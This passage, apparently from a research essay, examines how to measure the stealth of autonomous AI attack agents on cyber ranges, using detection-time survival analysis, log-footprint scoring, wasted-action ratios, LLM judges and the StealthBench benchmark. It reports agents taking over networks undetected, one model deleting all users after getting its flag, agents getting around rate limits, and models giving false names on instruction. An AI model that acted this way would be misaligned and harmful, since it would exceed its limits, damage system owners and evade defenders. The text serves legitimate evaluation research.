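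A falling hazard has several possible causes. The agents may have become quieter, since scanning tends to come early and the takeover of Velociraptor later. The defenders may also have caught the noisy runs first, leaving runs that had been quiet all along. Or a defender can lose its ability to detect anything. In one of these runs, alias2-mini locked itself out of the network with its own security settings.

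The third measure, restricted mean survival time, is the average time a run stays undetected up to a chosen limit τ. *Restricted mean survival time*, a paper on clinical trials, defines it as the mean of whichever is smaller, the survival time or the limit, and this equals the area under the survival curve:

RMST(τ) = ∫₀^τ S(t) dt.

The Kaplan-Meier curve is a series of steps, so the area under it is a sum of rectangles. With τ at 330 minutes, the area is 8 × 1 + 13 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.7 + 14 × 0.6 + 71 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.4 + 209 × 0.3, or about 137 minutes. The average run therefore spent about 137 of its 330 minutes undetected, two and a half times the mean time to detection among the detected runs.

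The restricted mean depends on the time limit, τ. It is 44 minutes when τ is 60 minutes, and the runs were too short to calculate it for a full day. Restricted means from two studies are comparable only if both use the same limit.

All these figures also pool two different defenders. Separating them shows why censoring matters:

| Enterprise range | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|
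| Runs detected | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mean of detected runs | 55 min | 54 min |
| Kaplan-Meier median | 49 min | 120 min |
| Restricted mean, limit 60 min | 44 min | 45 min |
| Restricted mean, limit 330 min | 110 min | 165 min |

The defenders have the same mean detection time if undetected runs are excluded. When those runs are included and time is measured over the full session, the same attacker went undetected for an average of 55 minutes longer against alias2-mini. Five runs per defender are too few to rule out chance as the cause of this difference.

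On the military range, Opus 4.6 detected all five attackers, in a median of 23 minutes. This was probably because the barriers confined the attackers to the edge of the network, where they kept scanning and guessing passwords. An agent that is stuck and keeps trying can be very easy to notice, unlike one that gives up early.

### Finishing, crashing and giving up

The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that censoring is unrelated to detection, so it treats a censored run as if it had the same later chance of detection as any other run still undetected at that point. This assumption is reasonable if an evaluator stops every run after 330 minutes, whatever the agent is doing.

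Runs that stop because of something that happens during the run differ from ordinary censored runs. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) gives the medical equivalent. In studies of how often breast cancer patients develop ovarian cancer, some patients die first and others have their ovaries removed as a preventive measure. Death makes ovarian cancer impossible, and the operation makes it much less likely. Satagopan and colleagues call both "competing risk events", because treating these patients as ordinary censored cases would assume that they could still develop the disease at the usual rate.

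Censoring a run when the agent finishes its task assumes that the defender would have gone on to detect it as often as it detects slower runs. This will probably make the estimated probability of detection too high, because an agent that has finished may do nothing more that a defender could notice, and the agents that finish soonest may have found routes that are harder to detect.

A crash unrelated to the attack, such as one caused by a power failure, does not bias the estimate. In the military run with no detection time for APT28, however, the agent crashed the range's console by attacking a remote-access service. If aggressive agents cause more crashes and also attract more attention, censoring their runs removes the ones the defender was most likely to catch, which makes the estimated probability of detection too low.

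Whether an attacker gives up is also related to its chance of detection, because an idle agent leaves little to find. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ended one run after 4 hours and 39 minutes, before the defender had noticed the attacker. They stopped because the attacker was making no progress, so the censoring wasn't independent. Defenders can also drop out. On the military range, the session of the defender facing APT44 ended before the attacker broke through a gateway, so nobody was left to notice the breach.

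More data of the same kind would not settle how large these errors are, because an evaluator can never learn when a defender would have caught an agent that crashed. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*, a review of the same problem in cancer research, points out that once one event happens, researchers never see when the other would have happened, so they cannot test whether the competing risks are independent.

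What an evaluator can calculate is the cumulative incidence, the share of all runs that end in detection by a given time while other endings remain possible. Satagopan and colleagues do this in two steps. They first calculate a Kaplan-Meier curve in which every kind of ending counts as an event. They then multiply the hazard of detection at each detection time by the value of that curve just before it, and add up the products:

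F(t) = sum of (dⱼ/nⱼ) × S(tⱼ₋₁) over all detection times up to t.

Here d counts only detections, and S(tⱼ₋₁) is the probability that a run has had no ending of any kind before tⱼ.

Opus 4.6 was the defender in five enterprise runs. It detected four attackers, at 21, 30, 49 and 121 minutes, and the Lazarus agent completed its takeover at 84 minutes. If the evaluators had stopped the Lazarus run at that point and treated it as censored, only one run would have remained at minute 121, and its detection would have brought the Kaplan-Meier curve to zero. The estimated probability of detection would have been 100 per cent, although the defender missed one attacker in five. The correct estimate is the cumulative incidence, 1/5 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/1 × 0.2 = 0.8.

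Balassone and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by running their sessions to a fixed length, but this counts the time after an agent has finished as time undetected. The Lazarus agent's 330 minutes, for example, include 246 minutes after its takeover. Counting only the first 84 minutes would lower the average for the ten enterprise runs from 137 to 113 minutes. The figures of 49 and 137 minutes don't account for competing events, and they can't be fully corrected because the study doesn't list when the other agents finished. Balassone and colleagues say that the decisive events on the enterprise range came in the first two to three hours, so the detections at 120 and 121 minutes may have come after the attacker had done most of the damage.

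An evaluator who records how and when each run ended can publish a separate cumulative incidence for detection, finishing undetected, crashing and giving up. At any time, these four figures and the share of runs still under way add up to 100 per cent.

### Early detection did not save the network

Detection time was a poor predictor of the outcome in these experiments. The fastest detection, at 8 minutes, came in the run where the attacker went on to take over all 12 machines, including the defender's own. On the military range, the defenders took between 10 and 90 minutes to detect attackers who never captured a machine. In the earlier study, alias2-mini detected the attacker on the enterprise range after about 20 minutes but lost 11 machines, as many as when the network had no defender. Opus 4.6 took about two hours and lost 6.

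Balassone and colleagues attribute the outcomes to the barriers between parts of the military network and to the defenders' preparation, above all changing the default passwords on security tools. Detection helps only if the defender can act on it. Against alias2-mini, the attacker already had working passwords, and the defender's first countermeasures were mostly in the wrong place.

The experiments were a weak test of whether detection time matters, though, because the outcome didn't vary within either range. All ten enterprise runs count as compromises, and none of the military runs does. Even that split depends on how the paper classifies two runs. It defines a compromise as control of the domain or of at least three machines. On the enterprise range, the APT44 agent got no further than two firewalls against Opus 4.6, which the paper counts as a compromise. On the military range, the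 APT44 agent also took two machines, after alias2-mini's session had ended, but the paper counts this as a successful defence.

A better test would keep the network and its passwords the same and vary only how soon the defender learns of the attack. It would show how much an earlier warning helps the defender. In the published runs, that effect can't be separated from the effects of the network and the defender's skill.

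### Minutes or actions?

An evaluator could also measure time to detection by counting the agent's actions before detection instead of minutes. All the formulas above would work the same way.

When the time an intruder goes undetected is measured in minutes, it depends partly on the experimenters' settings. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a study of AI defenders, set pauses of 1 to 60 seconds between the attacker's steps. (The study calls this pause "dwell", which is unrelated to dwell time in industry reports.) A shorter pause gives the defender less time to respond. With the one-second pause, the attacker obtained a digital certificate and tried to use it to steal credentials within a single cycle of the defender's checks. A longer pause could have given the defender a chance to intervene between those two steps.

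Elapsed time can also hide differences in behaviour. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) compares four language models over 400 attacks on the same machine. All four first tried to exploit a weakness after about 30 seconds, although some needed more actions than others. The model's computing time and the first network scans took up most of those 30 seconds.

Simulations often count steps instead of measuring time. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) measures how many steps an attacker takes to first do damage. Against a stealthy attacker, the best defence policy prevented damage for at least 18 steps in 95 per cent of cases, and the other two did so for at least 13. The comparison is fair within the simulator, but a step has no fixed duration, so the results don't show whether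 a human analyst would have had time to react.

An analyst, however, takes the same number of minutes to reach an alert in the queue whether the intruder is fast or slow. Suppose a detection rule raises an alert at an agent's 50th action, and an analyst opens the alert 35 minutes later and recognises the intrusion at once. Agent E takes 2 actions a minute and agent F takes 10.

| | Agent E | Agent F |
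|---|---|---|
| Alert | 25 min | 5 min |
| Detection | 60 min | 40 min |
| Actions before detection | 120 | 400 |

E stays undetected for more minutes, but F takes more than three times as many actions before it is detected. Both agents set off the alert at the same point, so neither is quieter per action, and the results differ only because of their speed. An evaluator who reports only minutes would rank E as stealthier, but counting only actions would reverse the ranking.

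The gap widens when several agents work together. In *Synthetic APTs*, the attacker could start additional agents to work on different parts of the network simultaneously. Ten agents that each take one action a minute perform 600 actions in an hour, compared with 60 for a single agent. If the evaluator timestamps every action and records which agent took it, readers can calculate the time to detection in either hours or actions and see how much of it depends on speed or on the number of agents.

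## What traces does an agent leave on machines and networks?

Alert counts and detection times depend on which behaviour a defender's rules cover, but an agent leaves traces even when no rule matches them. When the agent imitating the Lazarus Group took over eight machines through Velociraptor, the defender missed all of it, but the agent's commands still ran on those machines. Measuring these traces would show what a defender with better rules could have caught, or what an investigator could reconstruct a month later.

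An agent's footprint depends on what the machines record. If a machine doesn't log process starts, for example, a new process leaves no entry. Two agents' footprints are therefore comparable only if the logging was the same for both. An evaluator can record more than the defender sees, for instance by capturing all network traffic and comparing each disk before and after the run. These recordings have to be out of the agent's reach, because otherwise it could lower its footprint score by deleting logs.

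Logs can contain enough evidence to identify an attacker's techniques. In *CAM-LDS*, Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues (2026) ran scripted attacks with 243 labelled steps on a Linux network and gave the resulting logs and alerts to a language model. It identified the attack technique perfectly for about a third of the steps and adequately for another third. However, the researchers had already isolated the events that the attacks caused, which a real investigator would have to find first.

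### What to count

| Place | Quantity | What the number can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Processes started | One long-running program can do the work of hundreds of short ones |
| Host | Files written, changed or deleted | One altered system file can matter more than a thousand temporary files |
| Host | Accounts and settings changed | A before-and-after comparison misses changes that the agent reversed |
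| Host | Failed logins | An agent with a stolen password may have none |
| Host | Traces left after the run | Ordinary software leaves files behind too |
| Network | Machines and ports (numbered entry points for services) contacted | One contact may be a harmless check or a successful break-in |
| Network | Connections | One connection can carry a single command or hundreds |
| Network | Bytes sent and received | A small file can be the most valuable one |
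| Network | Regularity of timing | Updates and backups also run on a schedule |

Much of this would be missing from network records. *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* (2025) used a language model to infer attackers' techniques from network records, then compared its answers with notes on the same operations. Most of the techniques the model named were right, but it missed many that took place inside machines or in encrypted traffic.

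The coefficient of variation measures how regular a program's contacts are. It is the standard deviation of the intervals between contacts divided by their mean. A program that makes contact every 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, scores 0.05. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used this measure on a social network for AI agents to separate agents that posted on an automatic four-hour cycle from those that humans were steering. The method may not work as well on intrusions, because an intrusion agent usually has no such cycle. The gaps between its actions depend on how long its tools and model take.

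### Subtracting the background

Before every run, the evaluator restores a snapshot, a saved copy of the clean range. Newly started machines produce events of their own, so the evaluator waits for them to settle (Landauer and colleagues waited 15 minutes). The evaluator then records a control period, in which simulated users work and nobody attacks. After restoring the snapshot again, the evaluator runs the agent for the same length of time with the same users and subtracts the control figures from the agent run's figures.

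Suppose ten control periods average 9,000 process starts, with a standard deviation of 600, and none includes a new administrator account. The run with the agent has 9,400 process starts and one new administrator account. The extra 400 process starts are less than one standard deviation, so the users alone could account for them. The new account is much better evidence of the agent's activity. Subtracting totals works only for quantities that vary little between control periods. For the rest, the evaluator has to trace individual events to the agent.

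The agent trace shows when the agent issued each command and on which machine. If it ran a command on the file server at 10:14:05, a process that starts there a second later probably belongs to it. Landauer and colleagues made this matching easy by using an idle network and leaving at least 15 seconds between attack steps. Matching by time is harder when simulated users start programs in the same second or an AI agent runs several commands at once. Process numbers help in these cases. *SAGA* (2024) describes a system that matches log entries to attack commands by both process number and command. Each process also has a recorded parent, so an evaluator can identify everything the agent's session started directly.

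Delayed effects are harder to attribute. *AttackMate* (Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of attack automation tools, describes an attacker altering a script that the machine's scheduler later runs with full permissions. The commands that follow appear under the scheduler, as routine maintenance would, rather than under the attacker's session.

A provenance graph can restore the link between the attacker and the later commands. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges show how information passed between them. The attacker's editor wrote to the script and the scheduler read it, so the graph has a path from one to the other. An evaluator could measure the footprint as everything in the graph reachable from the agent's first action. This can overcount badly, because an agent that changes one widely used file would seem to have touched every program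 that reads it.

Researchers developed these graphs to catch intruders. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) claims that if the system records every flow of information, an intrusion's graph must differ from that of normal operation. The detection system *Kairos* (2023) relies on a related difference: unusual but harmless events tend to be isolated, while the events of an attack stay connected over a long time. An evaluator could use a control period with simulated users to check whether that is true of a particular range.

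### Weighting events by rarity

A footprint of 400 ordinary processes and one new administrator account shouldn't simply count as 401. One way to weight the events is by how rare they are in the background. If p is the share of background events that are of the same kind, an event counts for

I = −log₂ p

bits. Each halving of p adds one bit. An event with p = 1 in 2 counts for 1 bit, and one with p = 1 in 1,000,000 counts for about 20. An agent that causes ten of the common events scores 10 bits, while an agent that causes only the rare one scores twice as much.

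The rarest events are the hardest to score because the control periods may not contain them, which would make their estimated probability zero and their weight infinite. A simple remedy is to pretend that the event occurred once, which gives p = 1/(N + 1) after N background events. An unseen event then counts for about 20 bits if N is 999,999, but only 10 bits if N is 1,023, no more than the ten common events together. The same action can therefore double in weight just because the evaluator recorded the background for longer.

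Adding up bits also assumes that events are independent. If a failed login has a probability of 1 in 1,024, two hundred of them score 2,000 bits, a hundred times the score of the one-in-a-million event. That total is too high, because after the first few failures, more are to be expected. Counting each kind of event once per machine avoids this problem, but it also gives two failed logins the same score as two hundred.

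Rarity also depends on the comparison group. *Exploration of Enterprise Server Data to Assess Ease of Modeling System Behavior* (2022) found that scores changed with the length of the time window and with whether events were counted on one server or all of them. A nightly job that is routine on the backup server looks rare across the whole network. For an agent running on the backup server, the local count is probably better because it shows what is unusual there.

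Some attacks contain no rare parts. *GID* (2016) gives the example of an insider who leaks a password file through a text editor and a web server, both of which appear in many normal events. Only the combination is odd, so GID scores the interactions along a path as well as the programs and files. NoDoze, a system described in the survey *After the Breach* (2024), scores a whole path by how rare its steps have been in the past and how many other objects each one connects to. It also corrects for length, since a long path would otherwise score higher simply because it has more steps. An evaluator could use this method to compare agents by the most unusual path each one left. The number of routine commands would affect this score less than it would affect a sum over all events.

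### The ADS-24 logs

Few public datasets include both an attack and the ordinary work around it. One exception is *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* (2026), which Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues recorded on Crate, the cyber range of the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The logs come from *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), which tested automated defenders on ADS-24, a fictional network of 37 virtual machines for managing maintenance and spare parts.

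The data come from two-hour episodes run in April and May 2026, each with one attack. Every episode began half an hour after the range had restored the same snapshot. In some episodes, simulated users exchanged emails, opened files and worked on remote desktops, and a simulated administrator occasionally ran commands on other machines. The attacker was Lore, an automated tool that chooses its actions with machine-learning models and hand-written rules. Because Lore isn't a language model, researchers can't use the logs to learn what footprint an AI agent leaves, but they can use them to try out the measurement.

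For each episode, the dataset has the events Wazuh collected, Lore's log of its own actions, the defender's actions and, where users were present, a log of what they did. A researcher can therefore check an event against what the attacker and users did. Most defenders shut down or isolated machines, which also limited the traces Lore left. The episodes that started at midnight, when the defender did nothing, should give the cleanest measurements.

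Nyberg and colleagues introduced those undefended episodes after a fault had made the attacker, Lore, ineffective. They had at first attributed its failure to good defence. A faulty attacker would also seem to have a small footprint.

They also recorded the network with no attacker. Their software checks Wazuh's events every 30 seconds for signs of particular attack steps, such as an attempt to exploit a weakness. In these recordings, it falsely detected any given step in 1.7 per cent of checks without users and 3.3 per cent with them. Over the 240 checks in a two-hour episode, that is about four false detections per step without users and eight with them. Every published episode contains an attack, so anyone who reuses the data may have to estimate the background indirectly, for example from machines that Lore hasn't yet contacted.

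The biggest limitation for measuring footprints is that Wazuh stored an event only if it matched a rule. Nyberg and colleagues used Wazuh's default rules and added 586 from a public collection called Sigma, but activity that matched none of them is missing. A footprint calculated from these logs still depends partly on the rules, and the measure is meant to avoid that dependence. The machine where Lore started had no Wazuh sensor because of a technical mistake. In some episodes, isolating a machine stopped it from reporting events, and the dataset marks those episodes.

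Two other datasets fill some of the gaps. *DEDALE* covers four weeks of host and network data. The first two weeks contain only harmless activity, so they can serve as a control period for the fairly quiet eight-day attack that follows, which involves no brute-force password guessing. *The AInception Dataset* has raw host logs, network data and attack timelines from 15 simulations, some with simulated users.

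### AI agents, humans and scripts

Landauer and colleagues, in their paper on AttackMate, cite a 2022 study by Elgh that ran the same attacks by hand and with automated tools. The tools produced significantly more log data, with more events and more kinds of events, partly because many such tools install their own software on the target. But automation doesn't always leave recognisable traces. The AttackMate paper also reports that participants in cyber exercises could not tell attacks by Lore, an automated tool, from those of human red teams.

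The evidence on language models is more indirect. Three experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, considered over-thoroughness one of the best signs of an autonomous AI. One said that a human attacker might disguise a single function in a program, while an AI would disguise the whole codebase. If so, AI agents should leave more traces than humans, but the study did not measure this.

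Balassone and colleagues observed that agents with the same training data and tools leave the same scan patterns and login attempts, whichever group they imitate. Models still differ, however. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that make an agent write text, such as a change record, before it can collect credentials. From this text alone, a classifier correctly identified which of 15 models was running in 45 per cent of runs on one decoy and 54 per cent on another, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. Some decoys also include a question about which model the agent is, and most agents answer truthfully. Combining the text with these answers raised the figures to 91 and 92 per cent.

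In a smaller test, Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, and the models did so in 92 per cent of runs. Identification from their writing fell only slightly, from 81 per cent without the instruction to 77 per cent with it. Another decoy identified the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands, in 92 per cent of runs. This decoy worked partly by delaying a reply for 150 seconds and recording how the harness reacted.

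The decoys were designed to draw out these traces, so an ordinary network would probably yield fewer. Trace, an earlier system that Pasquini and colleagues cite, identified an agent's model family using only the shell commands it typed on a decoy machine. It was right in 98 per cent of sessions, though with only seven models and one scenario. Even a few traces may be enough for an investigator to identify the model. None of these studies had language models and human attackers pursue the same goal on copies of the same network, so they can't show which leaves more traces.

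### Small but obvious, large but ordinary

The number of traces an attack leaves is a poor guide to how conspicuous it is. Landauer and colleagues had Caldera, MITRE's widely used attack automation tool, alter the scheduled script with a single editing command. This involved only one process and one changed file, but the machine's audit log recorded the full command, including the malicious code and the address it would download more from. Anyone who read the entry would recognise an attack. When AttackMate made a similar change in an ordinary text editor, the log showed only that the editor had opened the file. Comparing the file with the clean snapshot would have exposed either change.

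A missing event can also be a trace. Recording network traffic by hand normally leaves two entries in the system log, one when the recording starts and one when it stops. Caldera never stopped the recording, so it left only the first. Counting entries makes its footprint half the size, but a recording that never ends is also odd.

A large footprint can look harmless when its records are of common kinds. On ADS-24, the simulated administrator connects to other machines and runs commands on them as part of the normal background. An intruder with the administrator's password could do the same on every machine, leaving thousands of records of kinds that are common in the control period. Rarity weighting would assign each record few bits. The order of the commands or the hour they ran might reveal the intruder, but a list of event types includes neither.

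## Can needless and careless actions be scored from the agent's own record?

The agent's trace records each command and what the agent had learned by then, so an evaluator can use it to find needless actions, which give a defender extra chances to notice the agent. The evaluator can count these actions, or ask a language model to read the trace and judge how carefully the agent behaved.

### Counting wasted actions

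A redundant action repeats a query whose answer the agent already has. A failed repeat is another attempt at something that has just failed, with nothing changed in between. A noisy action does something useful but causes far more activity than the step needs. The redundancy ratio is

R = (redundant actions + failed repeats) / all actions.

The efficiency ratio compares the run with a reference path, which is a list of actions known to reach the objective:

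E = actions on the reference path / actions the agent took.

Suppose an agent has an employee's password and wants a file from a locked folder on a file server.

| Step | Action | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the machines on the network, which include a backup server | Needed |
| 2 | Ask the file server which services it offers | Needed |
| 3 | Try to open the folder: refused | Reasonable attempt |
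| 4 | Try again in the same way: refused | Failed repeat |
| 5 | Ask the file server again which services it offers | Redundant |
| 6 | Ask all 250 machines which services they offer, to learn about the backup server | Noisy |
| 7 | Log in to the backup server and find an administrator's password | Needed |
| 8 | Log in to the file server as the administrator | Needed |
| 9 | Try to open the folder: it opens | Needed |
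| 10 | Copy the file | Needed |

Steps 4 and 5 are wasted, so R is 0.2. A script that looked for identical commands would also flag step 9 and report 0.3, but the agent had good reason to try again because it had gained new rights since step 3. Step 6 adds nothing to R and counts as one action in E, yet it caused 250 queries where one would have been enough. An evaluator can only capture this excess by counting queries or connections as well as actions.

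A redundancy ratio can also depend on whether it counts rounds or commands. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, a 2025 study of attacks on Windows company networks, one model sets tasks and another gets up to ten rounds to solve each. A round can contain several commands or none, so the two ratios could differ a lot.

Some repetition is sensible, because defenders change passwords and disconnect machines during an attack, and an answer from an hour ago may be out of date. An agent that checks whether an account still works before relying on it uses one query and may avoid several failures. A score that penalised every repeat would favour agents that act on stale information. A malfunction in the test environment can also cause repetition. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of errors by AI agents, used a text-matching script to find repeated actions, followed by a manual check that the agent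 had caused the repetition and not a malfunction. An evaluator could count a repeat as redundant only if the first answer was complete and nothing relevant had changed since, and should set this rule before seeing any results.

### The reference path decides the score

In the example, the evaluator's own walkthrough might omit the agent's steps 3, 4 and 5 and limit step 6 to one machine, which leaves seven actions and makes E 0.7. Someone who already knew where to find the administrator's password would need only steps 7 to 10, which makes E 0.4. A human tester who had to explore the network might have taken twelve actions, which makes E 1.2. The agent's behaviour is the same in all three cases. A path that relies on knowledge the agent lacks makes ordinary exploration look like waste, so the fairest reference is probably a group of human testers who start with the same information as the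 agent.

Researchers also use reference paths to label individual actions. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) compares language models' penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) with a standard walkthrough, and counts tasks outside the walkthrough as unnecessary. By that rule, three of the ten steps above are unnecessary. If the walkthrough had obtained the administrator's password from a web server instead of the backup server, steps 6 and 7 would also count as unnecessary even though they worked, bringing the total to five of the ten.

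*Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar's 2026 audit for the security firm ProjectDiscovery, examined the logs of AI agents attacking 54 test websites. Half of all successful runs departed from the path the designer intended, and some used a different weakness from the one the challenge was built around. Scoring the runs against a single reference path would therefore have mislabelled much of what those agents did.

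An evaluator can find needless actions without a reference path. Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, trained one of their attackers, which is not a language model, in a simulated company network. The simulator tracks which machines, services and files the attacker knows about or controls. The attacker lost 100 points for any action that left this state unchanged and 1 point for any other. An evaluator could use the same test to flag wasted actions automatically. It would catch steps 4 and 5, but it might also flag step 3, a reasonable first attempt, and any check that only confirmed what the agent believed.

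### Loops and dead ends in published tests

The largest figures for wasted effort come from *Incalmo*, by Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025). They ran several existing attack systems on ten networks, wrote a reference solution for each network and compared it with the logs by hand. They tested the best system, which let a language model type commands directly, with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the model and network, 47 to 90 per cent of its activity was irrelevant to the attack, and it carried out 6 to 41 per cent of the relevant tasks with incorrect commands.

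The paper gives the first percentage range as a share of commands in one place and of tasks in another, and one task can take many commands. "Irrelevant" actions also include attempts to exploit services that had no exploitable weakness, which an attacker may only discover by trying. Because the percentages compare the agents with an attacker who already knew the solution, they probably overstate how much of the activity was careless.

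Other studies describe loops without giving a rate. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) reports that penetration-testing agents frequently reissued commands they had already completed, especially when the parts of the system didn't share a memory. An agent with a persistent plan did this less. In *PenTest2.0* (2025), GPT-4o mini kept suggesting a command that had already failed. It also sometimes proposed compressing a machine's entire file system, a very noisy action that could crash a small machine. Both studies used older models, but loops haven't disappeared. In the 2026 tests by Ondřej and colleagues, language models had the highest success rate on an unfamiliar network but also got stuck repeating actions or choosing invalid ones. One agent in Koyalwar's audit read the correct machine name in a configuration file, then sent its requests to the wrong machine 24 times in a row.

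Some wasted actions are invisible to the defender. Singer and colleagues often saw PentestGPT, one of the systems they tested, try to cover its tracks by deleting the command history on the attacker's own machine. The defender had no access to that machine, so the deletion hid nothing, even though it looks like good operational security in the trace. The defender also can't see a mistyped command that fails before it reaches the network. Evaluators should therefore calculate the redundancy ratio separately for actions that reach the target.

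None of these studies tested whether agents that waste more actions get caught sooner. That seems likely, other things being equal, but the effect could be small where monitoring is poor. In *Synthetic APTs*, for example, one agent guessed passwords more than 80,000 times without the defender noticing.

### Asking a language model to judge

Counting can't determine whether a scan was broader than necessary or whether an agent should have left an account alone. Human experts can judge this, but reading hundreds of long traces is slow and expensive. Many researchers now use another language model as the judge and give it a rubric that defines failures.

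*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges with human penetration testers. Thirteen models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had avoided creating unnecessary processes, about three traces of an agent attacking a five-machine Windows network. The traces averaged 138 tool calls each. Caldwell and colleagues scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a judge that always matches the human testers.

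The best judge overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.83, but only 0.50 on the questions about operational security, where the thirteen models ranged from 0.00 to 0.88. Three traces are too few to rank the models, and current models may well do better. The judges were fairly consistent when they graded the same trace five times, so a judge can make the same mistake each time.

Some of the judges' mistakes concerned the behaviour that a stealth score is meant to measure. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the agent had avoided repeating scans for data it already had, and failed it for scanning too little. Other judges were told that the agent must not guess passwords by brute force, and failed it for cracking hashes, which means testing guesses against stolen scrambled passwords. A tester can do this on their own computer, where the defender can't see it, whereas every guess at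 a login page leaves a record. Caldwell and colleagues found that more precise wording fixed both errors.

Language-model judges may be better at spotting loops than side effects. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) had experts mark whether AI agents doing ordinary web tasks got stuck in a loop, and whether they took unnecessary actions that could have side effects. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges against those labels on 292 runs. Their F1 was 84 to 90 per cent for loops but only 27 to 34 per cent for side effects, so a high score on one question doesn't carry over to the other. The side-effect result is uncertain because only 19 of the runs had side effects, and neither result comes from intrusions.

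### How StealthBench works

StealthBench (Dawson and Wood, July 2026) is based on 11 incidents in which AI agents testing real companies' systems for weaknesses made mistakes that a careful professional would avoid. In one, an agent found a valid access key and put it in the body of a file it uploaded, which exposed the key in the target's logs. The incidents became 14 tasks, three of which add complications to the originals. Each task is a small web application with a security flaw that the agent has to exploit to obtain a flag, and there is always both a stealthy and a reckless way to do so.

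The tasks cover the six dimensions described earlier, from the handling of stolen credentials to needless actions. The prompt only tells the agent to investigate the target and write down the flag. It doesn't mention stealth, so the benchmark measures what agents do by default. An agent can take up to 50 turns, and each command can run for up to 30 seconds.

GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), GLM 5.2 (Zhipu) and Kimi K3 (Moonshot) each judge every run. Each judge receives the full trace and a rubric for the task's dimension, decides whether the agent failed, and gives a stealth score from 0 to 1. The majority vote decides whether the run counts as a failure. An unreadable answer counts as a vote for failure, which happened with 13 of 2,310 answers.

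The judges' instructions ask about any stealth failure, but the rubric defines failure for only one dimension, so a "clean" verdict doesn't show that the agent avoided every kind of stealth failure. An agent that handled a stolen key correctly but sent hundreds of needless requests might still pass the task about keys.

### What the eight models did

Dawson and Wood planned five runs of each task by each of eight models, or 560 in all. Errors at the companies hosting the models spoiled some runs, and after repeats the final dataset had 771. The agents obtained the flag in 527 runs (68.4 per cent), cleanly in 338 (43.8 per cent) and recklessly in 189 (24.5 per cent). The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded cleanly in 53.8 per cent of its runs. The clean success rate falls both when an agent is careless and when it can't solve the task. Counting only successful runs, 64 per cent were clean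 overall.

Two models behaved very differently when exploiting the same flaw. One application wrongly let an ordinary user create and change accounts. Arcee's Trinity Large Thinking proved the flaw by creating a throwaway account. GPT-5.6 Sol changed the role of an existing administrator, which gave it the flag, and then deleted all five users.

Continuing after success was a recurring problem. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should perhaps avoid destructive requests and got the flag with a harmless one, but then altered an existing project anyway. An efficiency ratio would miss this if the evaluator stopped counting when the agent reached its objective, so the count should continue to the end of the run.

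Dawson and Wood examined eight reckless runs in detail, chosen because the agents had explained their reasoning at length. The agents tended to treat rate limits, which block users who send too many requests, as obstacles to get around. One repeatedly said it should be careful, meaning that it should save its remaining requests while it tried more workarounds. We can't tell from these cases how common the pattern is, and the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Judges may also see more of some models' reasoning than of others'. Koyalwar found that open models showed their actual reasoning, while closed ones gave summaries that left out most of what he needed.

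The choice of models also limits the results. Claude Opus 5 refused the tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash took no action in 87 per cent of its runs, so neither has a score. GPT-5.6 Sol had to run with its reasoning setting at "none" to use the tools, which may have made it less careful.

### What the judges' agreement proves

All three judges agreed on 677 of the 770 runs with complete verdicts. On the other 93, two outvoted the third. If one picks a run and two of its judges at random, they agree about 92 per cent of the time. Some of that would happen by chance, since there are only two possible verdicts. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

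κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The published kappa of 0.834 implies that Pₑ is about 0.515, because (0.92 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) is roughly 0.83. On a common scale this is "almost perfect" agreement.

The agreement between the three models shows that they apply the rubrics in much the same way, but not that their verdicts are right. If all three mistook offline password cracking for an attack on a login page, kappa would be just as high. Dawson and Wood describe agreement as a measure of consistency. They leave to future work both a comparison with human experts and the question of whether EDR software would notice the behaviour the judges penalise, so the benchmark has neither human verdicts on its runs nor any record of detection. Humans did verify the 11 original incidents, so giving those traces to the judges would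 at least test whether they miss known failures.

The specificity of the rubrics probably explains part of the agreement. It is fairly easy to tell from a trace whether an agent changed an existing account. Verdicts typically split on less clear-cut behaviour, such as querying a series of addresses at a moderate rate, which could be reasonable exploration or needless noise. Agreement was therefore weakest on whether activity was needlessly noisy, which is central to stealth.

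All three judges were also among the models tested, according to the paper's results, although its list of limitations says only two were. The judges didn't know which model had produced each trace, but they might still have favoured traces that resembled their own behaviour. The rankings don't show whether this happened, since Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 came second and third but GPT-5.6 Sol tied for last. The individual verdicts are public, so other researchers could check whether each judge was more lenient with its own runs than the other two were.

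### Damage, attribution and detection

Several rubrics penalise something other than being noticeable. In the user-account task, the reckless agents damaged other people's accounts, and the clean solution was to create a new one. But defenders often look for new accounts, and on a monitored network creating one might raise an alert sooner than making a small edit to an existing account. Damage can lead to detection, because the owner of a deleted account may complain, but the applications had no users or defenders, so it is unknown whether it would have done so here.

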